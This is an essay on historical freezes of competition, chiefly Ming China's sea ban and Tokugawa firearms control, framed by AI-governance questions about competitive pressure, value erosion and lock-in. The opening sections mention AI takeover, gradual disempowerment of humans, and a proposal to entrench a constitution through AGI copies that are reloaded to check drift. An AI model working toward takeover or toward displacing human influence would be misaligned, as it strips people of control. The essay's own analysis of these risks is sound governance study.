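# Historical attempts to freeze competition or technology, and what they suggest for AI safety institutions

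## What it means to freeze a competition, and why the question is asked about AI

A freeze is a rule meant to stop rivals from gaining from a practice or technology they would otherwise pursue. Governments have tried it many times. Ming China banned private seafaring, Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms, and Britain outlawed the export of machinery. Between the world wars, the leading naval powers signed treaties limiting their fleets, and since 1968 most states have joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

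Some people who study the risks of AI are interested in such rules because they worry about competition in general, as well as about particular dangerous machines. They fear that rivalry between companies, states or eventually AI systems could lead to a world almost nobody wanted, and some of them would like institutions that could prevent this and that later generations could not easily undo. For example, the economist Robin Hanson's post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reports that the philosopher William MacAskill wants civilisation to create enough central power to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values.

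### How a society can end up where nobody wanted to go

The usual example is the spread of farming, which Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Land yields more food to farmers than to foragers, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers ate worse than foragers and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. No forager could choose for the whole species, and a band that refused to farm didn't stop its neighbours from farming.

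The history is less certain than the mechanism. Assadi concedes in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that nobody left a first-hand account of becoming a farmer, and the paper presents territorial competition only as a plausible reading of the evidence. That is probably enough for Assadi's purpose, because the example only has to show that a change this large could happen without anyone choosing it.

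Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition leads the world somewhere hardly anyone would have chosen. The test is what people would have chosen beforehand, even if their descendants like the result, because competition can also change what people want. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. The future cases are speculative. Digital minds might come to do most of the world's work, and if they are easy to copy and edit, the versions that compete best would multiply until minds with quite different goals were making the decisions. Or settlers might spread through space, and those who put all their resources into claiming more territory might gradually outnumber those who wanted the territory for something else.

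All these cases involve *competitive pressure*, which pushes people to adopt whatever wins against rivals, whether or not anyone wants the result. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, explained how it works on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He accepts the old saying that technology only opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition forces people through it. A group can ignore an invention until a rival uses it to gain an advantage. After that, the group must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it.

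Dafoe also coined the term *value erosion*, the lasting loss of what people care about because competition rewards something else. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, generalises from a race to build advanced AI, in which developers who expect the winner to take everything have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Intense competition likewise gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice any other value that makes them less competitive. Dafoe's present-day candidates for erosion are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Value erosion is a narrower idea than an evolutionary future, because it requires that people lose something of worth, whereas a future nobody chose could turn out fine.

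*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a slow version, in which people hand over government, culture and the economy to AI systems that do the work better. Each step is voluntary, but together they leave humans with little influence. The same paper acknowledges that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) relays the blunter claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

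The evidence on how strong the pressure is among AI developers consists mostly of models and opinion. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, describes a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or better than people can. Firms in the model see enormous value in being first, and unsafe development may end in catastrophe. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when the firms privately expect serious harm. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable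 product can change the incentives.

### Three conditions that could stop the pressure

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle be enough: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage.

A world government would hold a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere, and could use it to ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but have unwanted long-run effects. In the space example, it could assign property rights and take land back from settlers who broke the terms, if its police could reach them. No such government has ever existed, and it would also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that ruled for a million years and then split into competing states would have covered only a tiny part of the time left before Earth stops supporting life.

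Under strong multilateral coordination, separate actors keep to a common restraint with no ruler above them. Assadi takes a small working example from Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on shared resources. To avoid overfishing in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart not to interfere, drew lots for starting places, and moved each boat along one spot a day. Anyone who poached a spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the scheme themselves.

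States have done something similar with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but rival states face two obstacles that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. One is private information. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, but an enemy could learn from the proof how to destroy them. The other is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed resources. This makes that country stronger, and the weaker one has no assurance that it won't demand more later.

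A strong defensive advantage would largely remove the need to coordinate. If five states had no practical way to attack one another, each could keep its own practices, however inefficient. The sea may once have protected the foragers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean from farmers, who could not reach them. But safety from attack is not quite enough. As Assadi and the interviewer agree on Hear This Idea, if whoever first reaches a star keeps it permanently, the people most obsessed with grabbing stars may end up with most of them without attacking anyone.

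### A lower bound, and the premise under it

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing, then its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as a product:

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no strong coordination} \mid \text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage} \mid \text{neither of the other two})$$

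The later terms are conditional because the failures may be correlated. For example, divisions that prevent the world from forming a government may also prevent it from keeping its agreements.

Some invented numbers show how the bound works. If there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage given both, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. A 10% chance, also invented, that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would lower this to about 19%. With the first two numbers unchanged, the original bound falls below 1% only if the chance of no defensive advantage is under about 2.4%. Assadi's point is that dismissing an evolutionary future takes great confidence that at least one of the three conditions will arrive. In the interview, Assadi put the bound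 at around one tenth, without much conviction.

The result is a lower bound because the conditions only make choice possible. A world government might still make mistakes or decide not to interfere, and every such case adds to the total.

The argument depends on the premise that nothing besides the three conditions could stop the pressure. Assadi's model sets the chance of an evolutionary future at 100% when all three are missing. If the right figure is 60%, the minimum chance implied by the invented numbers falls to 0.6 × 0.21, or about 13%. It could fall much further if something nobody has thought of could also stop the pressure.

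One possibility is that competitive pressure is weak. There is no world government today, yet many countries still restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi answers that the present is unusual. Incomes far above subsistence leave people room to do things that don't pay, and technology changes so fast that competition never finishes eliminating losing practices. If growth eventually hits physical limits while populations keep rising, both sources of slack could disappear. This argument concerns the very long run and depends on continued population growth. Assadi treats such growth as an open question for humans, but as easier to argue for in the case of digital minds that can copy themselves.

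Another possibility is that competition itself produces things people value. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that cooperation is a powerful competitive strategy because a group beats scattered individuals, though a group needs ways to punish cheats to hold together. On this account, kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all came out of harsh competition, and societies of AIs might develop something similar. Millidge says this depends on conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and lasting reputations, and grants that AIs may not meet them.

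Whether Millidge's argument weakens the bound depends on which of Assadi's definitions of an evolutionary future one uses. In the paper, the world must end up significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen. If the outcome happened to match what they would have chosen, the world would avoid an evolutionary future with none of the three conditions in place, and the premise would be false. In the interview, Assadi emphasizes whether anyone had the power to choose. The same lucky outcome would then still count as an evolutionary future, which makes the premise nearly true by definition, but the 21% is no longer much of a guide to the chance of a bad outcome.

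### Decrees, treaties and things that merely fell out of use

A freeze can be seen as an attempt to create one of Assadi's conditions, usually over much less than the whole world. A decree relies on a government's force inside its own borders, while a treaty relies on coordination.

A freeze forbids something that someone still wants and expects to gain from. Many technologies have disappeared without one. Railways, for example, gave up steam locomotives largely because diesel and electric ones were cheaper to run. Such cases are no evidence that people can hold back from an advantage, because the abandoned technology no longer offered one.

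A ruler can use police and courts to enforce a freeze on competition among subjects, but an *outside competitor*, meaning a rival whom the authority behind the freeze cannot bind, may carry on as before. When rivals agree on a freeze, the agreement binds everyone who signs, but they have no police force above them to enforce it. Each has to worry about *defection*, which is gaining an advantage by breaking or evading a restraint that others keep. (Subjects can also defect from a decree, for instance by smuggling.) So the parties to a treaty often want *verification*, which is checking by inspection or other evidence that everyone is keeping to the restraint.

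Verification can fail in ways that are hard to detect. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers while secretly passing objects that were not real warheads. In the winning program, an object with very little fissile material could register as a warhead, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

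*Entrenchment* means making a rule or institution hard to change later. It differs from freezing, since a freeze may come up for renewal every few years and a constitution can entrench the freedom to compete. Preventing value erosion permanently requires a restraint that is also entrenched, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AGI might provide one. A dominant power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the means to do it, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Assadi doubts that trying to stop value erosion would be easy or safe.

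### Four questions to ask of any freeze

The dates of a law alone are a poor guide to how long a freeze lasted, since a ban can remain law for decades after officials stop enforcing it. It also matters whom the freeze served. Assadi specifies that a world government would enable choice "by leaders", and what leaders choose may be no more welcome to everyone else than what competition would have produced. What eroded the freeze matters too, because a remedy for one cause could be useless against another. Subjects may have evaded it, a signatory may have defected, an outside competitor may have appeared, or the authority may have lost interest.

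The hardest question is what would have happened without the freeze, because nobody observed it. A two-century ban may have restrained almost nothing if few people wanted what it forbade, so a fifteen-year ban on something many people wanted could have made more difference. Historians can compare places with and without the rule, or behavior just before it was introduced and just after it ended, but other conditions usually change along with the rule.

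## Ming China's bans on private seafaring, 1371 to 1567

Under Zhu Yuanzhang, the Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, the court forbade private seafaring and overseas trade. Historians call this policy the *haijin*, or sea ban. This freeze by decree set the government against subjects who wanted to profit from foreign trade. Coastal officials ignored the law for long stretches. When the court tried to enforce it rigorously, around 1550, many traders turned to piracy, and in 1567 the court gave up much of the ban.

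### What the emperor forbade, and why

The earliest order against private seafaring in the Ming records dates from the twelfth lunar month of 1371. In it, the emperor told the commander in Zhejiang, on the east coast, to "continue prohibiting" residents from sailing privately, so some restriction probably already existed. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, counts at least sixty-one orders that reaffirmed or clarified the ban before 1567.

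Private voyages overseas and private dealings with foreign states were illegal from the start. The Great Ming Code, the dynasty's main body of law, banned the export of weapons, horses, farm cattle, coins, cloth and silk, and set the death penalty for anyone who went abroad and leaked information to foreigners. The emperor added gold and silver to the contraband list in 1390. In 1404 the Yongle emperor, one of Hongwu's sons, outlawed building or owning seagoing ships. But coastal fishing was illegal only from 1384 to 1437, and the Code allowed people to ship goods along the coast if they paid tax. Siu therefore describes the haijin as a control on leaving the country and on contact with foreigners. The word does not appear in the records until 1521, 150 years after the first order.

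Hongwu had several reasons for the ban. Two warlords, Zhang Shicheng and Fang Guozhen, had opposed him from the coast, and he feared their remaining supporters. Raiders from Japan, whom the Chinese called *wokou*, were stealing grain and kidnapping people to sell as slaves. He also wanted to control all relations with foreign rulers himself.

Siu, who works from records of court debates, adds that the court wanted to earn more from maritime trade, stop precious metals from flowing abroad, and keep gunpowder technology out of foreign hands. The last aim makes the haijin partly an attempt to stop a military technology from spreading. In Siu's view, officials worried less about pirates than about instability in the states across the sea. The economists Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, relay another explanation, that the emperors followed a Confucian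 preference for farming over commerce. Court debates are good evidence of officials' aims but weaker evidence of their results. The revenue motive also fits how the court organised the trade it allowed.

### Legal trade as a court monopoly

Most legal trade took place through the tribute system. A foreign ruler sent envoys with local products, and they knelt and bowed their heads to the ground before the emperor, who gave them presents of equal or greater value. The envoys' ships also carried goods for sale. Ming officials bought what they wanted at prices they set, and government brokers handled sales of the rest to Chinese merchants. *Oceans of History, Seas of Change* (Zurndorfer, 2016) reports that missions from Southeast Asia had to land at Guangzhou, those from the Ryukyu Islands (now part of Japan) at Quanzhou, and those from Japan and Korea at Ningbo. Envoys from about sixty countries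 made some three hundred trips between 1400 and 1500.

Earlier dynasties had let Chinese merchants sail abroad and had taxed what they brought home. Siu argues that the early Ming court became a trader instead of a tax collector. It bought pepper and sappanwood, a source of red dye, from overseas, stocked them in national storehouses and gave some of them out as awards. It also tried to control the supply and price of the Chinese goods that foreigners wanted. Any merchant free to sail to Java could have undercut the court's pepper, so the ban protected the court's monopoly by stopping the emperor's subjects from competing for overseas trade.

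### Zheng He's fleets and the ban on private sailing

The court's own ventures at sea peaked between 1405 and 1433, when the eunuch Zheng He led state fleets of hundreds of ships and tens of thousands of men as far as East Africa. The haijin was already over thirty years old when the first fleet sailed, though popular accounts often merge it with the end of these voyages, as if China had been exploring the oceans freely and then outlawed ocean travel. The Yongle emperor outlawed private seagoing ships only a year before he sent that first fleet. Siu lists four orders against private seafaring or trade from his reign, and four more from 1431 and 1433, when the last voyage set out and returned. Both the state fleets and the bans kept overseas trade in the court's hands.

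The voyages ended largely because of a dispute over money. Siu describes how the emperors and the civil officials competed for revenue. The emperors controlled the goods that the fleets brought back, while the officials had to fund the emperors' projects. The officials got their way in the second half of the 1430s, once a child was on the throne. Zurndorfer also cites the historian Timothy Brook's explanation that the tribute system was by then working well enough not to need such extravagant return visits. After the Mongols captured the emperor in battle in 1449, the court focused mostly on the northern frontier.

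If anything, the end of the voyages loosened the ban on private sailing, because the court had less of a monopoly to protect. In 1437 it let people fish at sea again, and smugglers could use fishing boats as cover.

### A century of toleration, then the closures of the 1520s

By the 1380s, Hongwu had backed his orders with 450 naval garrisons along the coast, manned by 100,000 soldiers. *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* (2019) attributes the garrisons' later decay to a court that focused on its land frontiers and had little interest in the coast. Local officials also had reasons to ignore illegal trade, since it helped the coastal economy and some of them took part in it. Many of the smugglers caught before 1529 had officials or military officers as partners.

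Private trade therefore grew under the ban. Zurndorfer, drawing on the historian Roderich Ptak, describes two regular Chinese trading routes in the fifteenth century. The western one ran from Guangzhou to Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and on to the Malay peninsula and Java. The eastern one linked Quanzhou with the Ryukyus, the Philippines and Borneo. The ban also led Chinese traders already abroad to stay indefinitely, which the court presumably did not want. They formed permanent communities and kept trading where no Ming official could reach them.

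Some provinces went further and taxed the trade. In 1509, officials at Guangzhou won permission to relax some restrictions and charge a 20% duty on incoming cargo. An order of June 1517 confirmed a 20% tax on goods that arrived with tribute missions and barred officials from obstructing the ships. The court's official chronicle records the order under the reign name *Zheng-de*.

Portuguese traders reached Guangzhou in 1517, and a few years later some of them sailed up the Pearl River without permission and refused to leave. The Portuguese lost a series of fights, and the court banned them in 1522. In 1523 two rival Japanese noble families each sent a tribute mission to Ningbo, and their quarrel turned into widespread looting of the city. The court suspended trade with Japan. It later accepted two more Japanese missions, but by mid-century it was refusing them altogether. In 1525 the Ministry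 of Justice also outlawed ships with two masts.

These closures came just as the trade was becoming far more valuable. New silver mines opened in Japan in the 1530s and 1540s, and China, whose paper money had collapsed, needed silver as currency for its growing economy. Japanese lords who obtained Chinese silk through tribute missions could sell it for ten times its original price. European demand was rising too. A merchant in the 1580s could buy a load of raw silk in the lower Yangzi region for 100 ounces of silver and sell it in the Philippines for 500. The bans could not reduce the incentive to trade, so buyers and sellers moved to islands just off the coast.

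### How suppression turned traders into pirates

By the 1540s more than 130 Chinese merchant groups were trading illegally along the coast, and quite a few were armed. Their largest base was Shuangyu, an island near Ningbo, where they exchanged silk and porcelain for Japanese silver and goods the Portuguese brought. They needed to come ashore regularly to buy their stock, and as long as officials allowed this, they had little reason to steal it.

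In the late 1540s the court ordered an official named Zhu Wan to clear the coast of smugglers. Ming forces destroyed the base at Shuangyu, and in 1548 and 1549 they sank more than 1,200 illegal boats and killed hundreds of smugglers. Influential families who profited from the trade turned the court against Zhu Wan, who killed himself, but the suppression continued. From about 1550 coastal forces stopped merchants from landing at all. The authorities organised households into groups of ten, and if anyone in a group did business with the smugglers, all ten households faced execution. In 1551 the court banned even fishing boats.

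The merchants still had ships, crews, weapons and foreign customers, but now they had no peaceful way to get silk, so some began to take it by force. Between 1550 and 1567 pirates made more than thirty attacks a year, compared with about one a year over most of the previous two centuries. They raided more than two-thirds of the coastal prefectures (the administrative level between a province and a county) and occupied a third of them. Chinese writers kept calling them wokou, or Japanese pirates, although by Kung and Ma's count more than 80% were Chinese.

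Wang Zhi was the most powerful of them. He led an alliance of the merchant groups from a base in western Japan, and is said to have commanded several hundred ships and more than 100,000 men, though these figures may well be exaggerated. Before the crackdown he had been a large-scale smuggler. Afterwards he told the authorities that if they reopened the customs houses in Zhejiang's ports and permitted trade with Japan, the pirates would not return. Wang had an interest in saying so, but at least one official described the same pattern. Xu Fuyuan, a governor of Fujian, the province south of Zhejiang, wrote that "when the market is closed merchants become pirates", and that they change back when it opens.

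However, the ban cannot explain all of the piracy. Zurndorfer mentions an earlier, smaller wave between 1504 and 1524, when enforcement was fairly loose. Zurndorfer also discusses the historian Robert Antony, who emphasises that commercial growth left behind many poor fishing families, who could join a pirate crew when fishing failed. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, names the ban and a shortage of money in circulation as the two main causes.

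### Measuring the effect of the crackdown

Kung and Ma tried to test whether the crackdown caused the piracy. If the pirates were frustrated merchants, they should have attacked the places with the most to trade, and mainly while the court was enforcing the ban.

Kung and Ma counted every case in the Ming court's official chronicle of pirates using violence to obtain goods on shore. This gave them a yearly number of attacks for each of 33 coastal prefectures from 1371 to 1640. They checked their counts against a 1934 study compiled from other sources, including local histories, and found a correlation of 0.82.

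Nobody recorded how much each prefecture could have exported, so they needed a proxy. Silk was the product that pirates and foreign buyers most wanted, and the imperial government had set up silk bureaus in centres of production. Kung and Ma treated the 11 prefectures with a bureau as silk centres and compared them with the other 22. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{attacks}_{it} = \beta_1(\text{silk}_i \times \text{post1550}_t) + \beta_2(\text{silk}_i \times \text{post1567}_t) + \text{controls}_{it} + \text{prefecture}_i + \text{year}_t + \text{error}_{it}$$

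Here *i* is the prefecture and *t* is the year. The prefecture term removes permanent differences between places, such as a coastline that is easy to raid. The year term removes anything that affected the whole coast equally in a given year. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more attacks rose in silk centres than elsewhere once the crackdown began, and β₂ measures how that gap changed after trade became legal. The controls cover famine, population density, naval garrisons and offshore islands.

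The estimates are 1.308 for β₁ and −1.307 for β₂. The gap between silk centres and other prefectures opened when the crackdown began and closed almost exactly when it ended. With a separate estimate for every year, the model shows no gap until 1551.

The outcome in Kung and Ma's model is the number of attacks, so the coefficient means about 1.3 *additional* attacks per prefecture per year in the silk centres. They describe this as a rise in attacks that was 1.3 times greater there, which makes the effect sound smaller than it is. Suppose attacks along the whole coast rose from almost none before 1550 to 30 a year. An extra 1.3 in each of the 11 silk centres would account for about 14 of them. If the other 16 were spread evenly over all 33 prefectures, an ordinary prefecture would have roughly 0.5 attacks a year and a silk centre 1.8, or nearly four times as many.

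Silk centres were also rich, which could itself have attracted pirates. To address this, Kung and Ma used the share of loamy land in each district, which helps to predict where people made silk. Silkworms eat fresh mulberry leaves, which spoil too quickly to travel far, and mulberry trees on the Chinese coast grow best in loamy soil. Pirates had no interest in the soil itself. Using only the differences in silk production that soil predicts, the estimate rises to between 2.6 and 3.1 additional attacks. Loamy soil is also good for wheat, which could make a district rich without silk, so the model that gives the higher figure also accounts for grain taxes and the land's suitability for staple crops.

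In other checks, replacing silk bureaus with old trading ports gives an estimate of 1.41. Limiting the data to 1522–1572, so that the years before and during the crackdown fall under a single emperor, gives 1.35. Allowing for European shipping and Japan's civil wars barely changes the result.

This is good evidence that the pirates went where the trade goods were during the crackdown, but weaker evidence that the crackdown caused the whole rise. The court changed its policy along the entire coast at once, which left no stretch under the old toleration for comparison, and the year term absorbs any rise that all the prefectures shared. Anything else that began around 1550, faded by the late 1560s and made silk districts especially attractive to raiders would produce the same pattern. Ming commanders were also fighting the pirates in the 1560s, and the number of garrisons is a poor measure of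 how well they fought. Because the same fleets often raided neighbouring prefectures, the 33 prefectures provide less information than 33 independent cases would.

Guangdong, in the far south, suffered fewer pirate attacks than the silk-producing coast. Kung and Ma explain this by its lower silk production, but Guangdong was also the province where officials quietly came to terms with the Portuguese in the 1550s, took a 20% duty from them and let them settle at Macao in 1557. Traders there had another way to get silk. If this helped to keep the peace, it fits the idea that closing the market created pirates, but it also means that Kung and Ma may have attributed some of the effect of local toleration to silk production.

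### The opening of 1567

The Longqing emperor came to the throne in 1567, and the court soon began to license Chinese ships for foreign trade. The licensed port was Yuegang (Moon Harbour), long a centre of smuggling, in the Zhangzhou district of Fujian. Pirate attacks fell back to their old level and stayed low until the dynasty ended in 1644.

The opening was limited. Foreigners still could not land in China except on tribute missions. Trade with Japan, which Wang Zhi had asked for before his death in 1560, remained illegal for the rest of the Ming dynasty. The original scheme allowed 50 licences, with two or three ships for each destination, but by 1589 officials could no longer hold to those numbers. According to the court chronicle, a senior official in Fujian called the original limits impossible to apply but still wanted a cap, and complained that the major traders were dealing secretly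 with the Japanese. Zurndorfer reports that Luzon in the Philippines, the most popular destination, came to have sixteen permits a year, while Spanish records show many more Chinese ships arriving in Manila, and Japanese records show scores of them at Nagasaki, for which nobody had a licence. The licensing system had broken down by the 1620s.

Historians disagree about why the court relaxed the ban. The usual view is that it gave in to pressure from the coast. Local officials had petitioned repeatedly for the change, the raids had wrecked the coastal economy, and a new emperor could reverse the policy without admitting a mistake of his own. Lim's *From Haijin to Kaihai* argues instead that the opening was the last step in a gradual search for a workable policy under the previous emperor, Jiajing, who reigned from 1522 to 1566. On this account, the demands of coastal people mattered less than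 the court's willingness to accept the situation on its own terms.

The terms of the opening fit Lim's argument fairly well, since a government that had simply surrendered would probably not have kept Japan out or rationed the licences. Siu also lists edicts from 1556, 1558 and 1560, at the height of the piracy, confirming that coastal residents could fish and ship goods along the coast, so the court was already easing parts of the ban. But the same emperor had presided over the mass executions and the ban on fishing boats, and it is hard to see those as steps towards an opening. The "reality on the coast" that Lim thinks the court accepted also existed largely because coastal people had refused to stop trading. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether anyone at court listened to the petitions. In both, the court had learned that it could not enforce the ban without more harm than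 it was willing to accept.

The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, returned to prohibition, this time because it was fighting Ming loyalists under the Zheng family, who lived by sea trade and took Taiwan in 1662. To cut them off from supplies and recruits, the Qing forced people along the coast to move inland. EncycloReader dates this policy from 1661 to 1683 and describes it as devastating for the coastal communities. Once the Qing had seized Taiwan, they opened the ports to foreign trade. Their ban ended soon after the enemy it targeted was defeated, while Hongwu's ban outlasted the warlords he had feared by well over a century. For people who made their living from the sea, the law could change several times within a few generations. Chen (2018) describes coastal groups whose activities the authorities approved at some times and outlawed at others.

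### Who gained and who paid

The court gained most from the ban in its early decades. If Siu is right about the revenue, the ban gave the court a profitable monopoly as well as more control over foreign relations. The positions of the officials and eunuchs who ran the tribute trade depended on keeping other trade channels closed. The Ryukyu kingdom also benefited. The Ming supplied it with ships and sailors until 1435, and it became a major centre for trade between countries that could not easily trade with China directly.

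Later, the main winners were smugglers with powerful friends. A ban enforced only against people without protection gives an advantage to those who have it. Zurndorfer suggests that influential officials from the southeast coast had much to lose if the state intervened there in earnest, and that their influence may have secured the bans of 1525 and 1551. This is a surmise, but people with a stake in illegal trade might have wanted it to stay illegal, because the law kept out competitors and kept tax collectors away.

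Foreign traders took much of the business that the court denied to its own merchants. The Ming could fight the Portuguese at Guangzhou but had no authority over them in Japan or Malacca. From the 1550s, the Portuguese profited by carrying Chinese silk to Japan and bringing back silver, on a route closed to Chinese and Japanese merchants. The Ming continued to ban trade with Japan after 1567, which protected this Portuguese business for decades.

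Ordinary coastal residents lost the most. They lost their livelihoods when officials enforced the ban, risked death for a neighbour's smuggling, and then suffered pirate raids. In coastal Jiangsu and Zhejiang, 77 counties, nearly 80% of the total, are said to have built walls against the pirates.

### Did the bans cost China its lead?

In 1400 Chinese shipbuilding was probably the most advanced in the world, but four centuries later Europe was far ahead in most technologies. A well-known explanation is that the Ming, by using the haijin to shut out foreign trade and competition, gave up the sea and began a decline that ended with British warships forcing China's ports open in the Opium War of 1839–42. The historian of science Joseph Needham wrote that China's naval possibilities "had been done to death" with the end of Zheng He's voyages. Kung and Ma place their work in this tradition, as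 support for the view that economic isolation helps explain why China's growth diverged from the West's.

Many specialists now reject the story, or at least its simple form. Siu thinks it appeals partly because it neatly explains why East Asia failed to modernise when Europe did. Zurndorfer's survey describes a Ming economy that grew richer through the fifteenth century, while the ban was in force, and a busy trading network across the South China Sea centred on Chinese merchants and goods. Legal trade boomed after 1567. About half of the world's known silver output between 1500 and 1800 ended up in China, because foreigners wanted what China made.

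The evidence also suggests that China did not suddenly lose its seafaring skills. Around 1500, well over a century into the ban, Japanese shipbuilders copied Chinese designs to make their own ships faster and more seaworthy. A Chinese pilot's guide, probably derived from a book printed in 1537, gives compass bearings for routes to Japan, Southeast Asia and the Persian Gulf, so people were still using and recording those routes while private voyages along them were illegal.

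The timing also counts against the claim that the haijin cost China its lead. The court enforced the ban rigorously for only a small part of its two centuries, and it legalised most private trade long before Europe industrialised. The damage from a ban that many traders evaded would have had to last through a much longer period of freer trade. This is possible, since rules against large private ships may have discouraged investment in better ones, and smugglers had good reason to avoid attention. The revisionist evidence also doesn't rule out that trade, and the exchange of ideas that came with it, would have grown faster without the ban. But China and Europe differed in too many other ways for the bans to be the main reason China fell behind.

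The cost to the Ming treasury is easier to see. The court could not tax a trade it refused to recognise, and it still drew most of its revenue from farmland. In 1552, during the pirate war, the Ministry of Revenue reported yearly spending of nearly six million ounces of silver on the imperial household and border defence, and an income of less than half that.

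## Tokugawa Japan's control of firearms, 1588 to 1867

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 to 1867. When they took power, Japanese armies fought with thousands of guns. Under their government, the shogunate, Japan went more than two centuries with almost no war and little improvement in its weapons. The shogunate supervised gunsmiths, kept the families of regional lords in its capital and closed the country to most foreign trade. The Japanese kept a great many guns, most visibly in the villages, although a popular 1979 book concluded that they had given up the gun. But the lords stopped competing to have more and better guns.

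### How guns spread after 1543

In the traditional account, Portuguese traders on a stranded ship brought the first matchlocks to Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan, in 1543. (A matchlock fires when a slow-burning cord touches the powder.) The island's lord bought two and told his smiths to copy them. They could make the barrel but couldn't seal its rear end until a smith who arrived on another foreign ship showed them how. Japan's lords had been fighting each other for generations, so the guns sold quickly. Within about ten years, there were gunmaking centres around the country, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* (2022), a Japanese government ministry's text for visitors.

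One passenger on the ship was Chinese, and talked with a local headman by writing characters in the sand with a stick. In *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student thesis on Japanese gunmaking, Murase (村瀬) identifies the passenger as Wang Zhi, the smuggler who later led the pirate alliance on the Ming coast. Murase also reports the historian Udagawa Takehisa's argument that smugglers brought firearms to Japan independently of the Portuguese. In the 1540s, the king of Korea complained to the Ming court that the Japanese, who used to have no firearms, now had plenty. If Udagawa is right, the smugglers whom the Ming bans had failed to stop were also spreading the gunpowder weapons that the Ming wanted to keep from foreigners.

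Guns were at first rare enough to serve as diplomatic presents, but by the end of the sixteenth century they were ordinary equipment. In 1592 the Date, a northern family, sent 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers to join the invasion of Korea. In 1600 they fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen, 200 archers and 420 horsemen.

### One system of control

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying Japan, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. His decree, known as the sword hunt, covered swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms, but the collectors mostly took blades. A list from Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another list, from 1590, has 26 guns and nearly 3,000 long and short swords. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) draws on the work of Japanese historians to argue that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to separate warriors,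 who could wear a long and a short sword in public, from everyone else.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan in 1600, two years after Hideyoshi's death. Some of the powerful lords he defeated kept their own domains and armies, so he and his successors had to restrain them.

The Tokugawa began by controlling the gunsmiths. By the usual account, in 1607 Ieyasu made Kunitomo, in present-day Nagahama, the only authorised centre of gun and gunpowder production. The smiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting the sale. When orders ran short and some smiths left, a commissioner paid the rest a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that poverty would not drive them to unauthorised work.

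Parts of this account are doubtful. Kunitomo can't have been the only place allowed to make guns, because the port of Sakai, near Osaka, took orders for thousands of them in the 1650s. Murase also points out that a letter setting out the early rules and stipends survives only in a copy. Members of Kunitomo's leading families produced the copy in 1812, during a dispute over their privileges, with a note that the original was lost. The letter refers to a group of four elders that did not exist at its supposed date.

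The stipends seem to have been real, though ordinary smiths disliked them. In the 1610s the shogunate granted Kunitomo 174 *koku* of rice a year (one koku could feed about one person for a year). The village heads took 90, which left little for everyone else. The smiths asked for gun orders instead, were refused, and then offered to give up the stipend. The shogunate eventually agreed to take 580 koku's worth of guns each year.

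Other rules applied to the lords directly. From 1635 they had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, and their wives and heirs had to live there permanently as hostages. Lords were expected to travel with a retinue and keep a house in Edo that suited their rank, which left them less money for an army. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads watched for guns being taken into Edo and for lords' wives leaving it.

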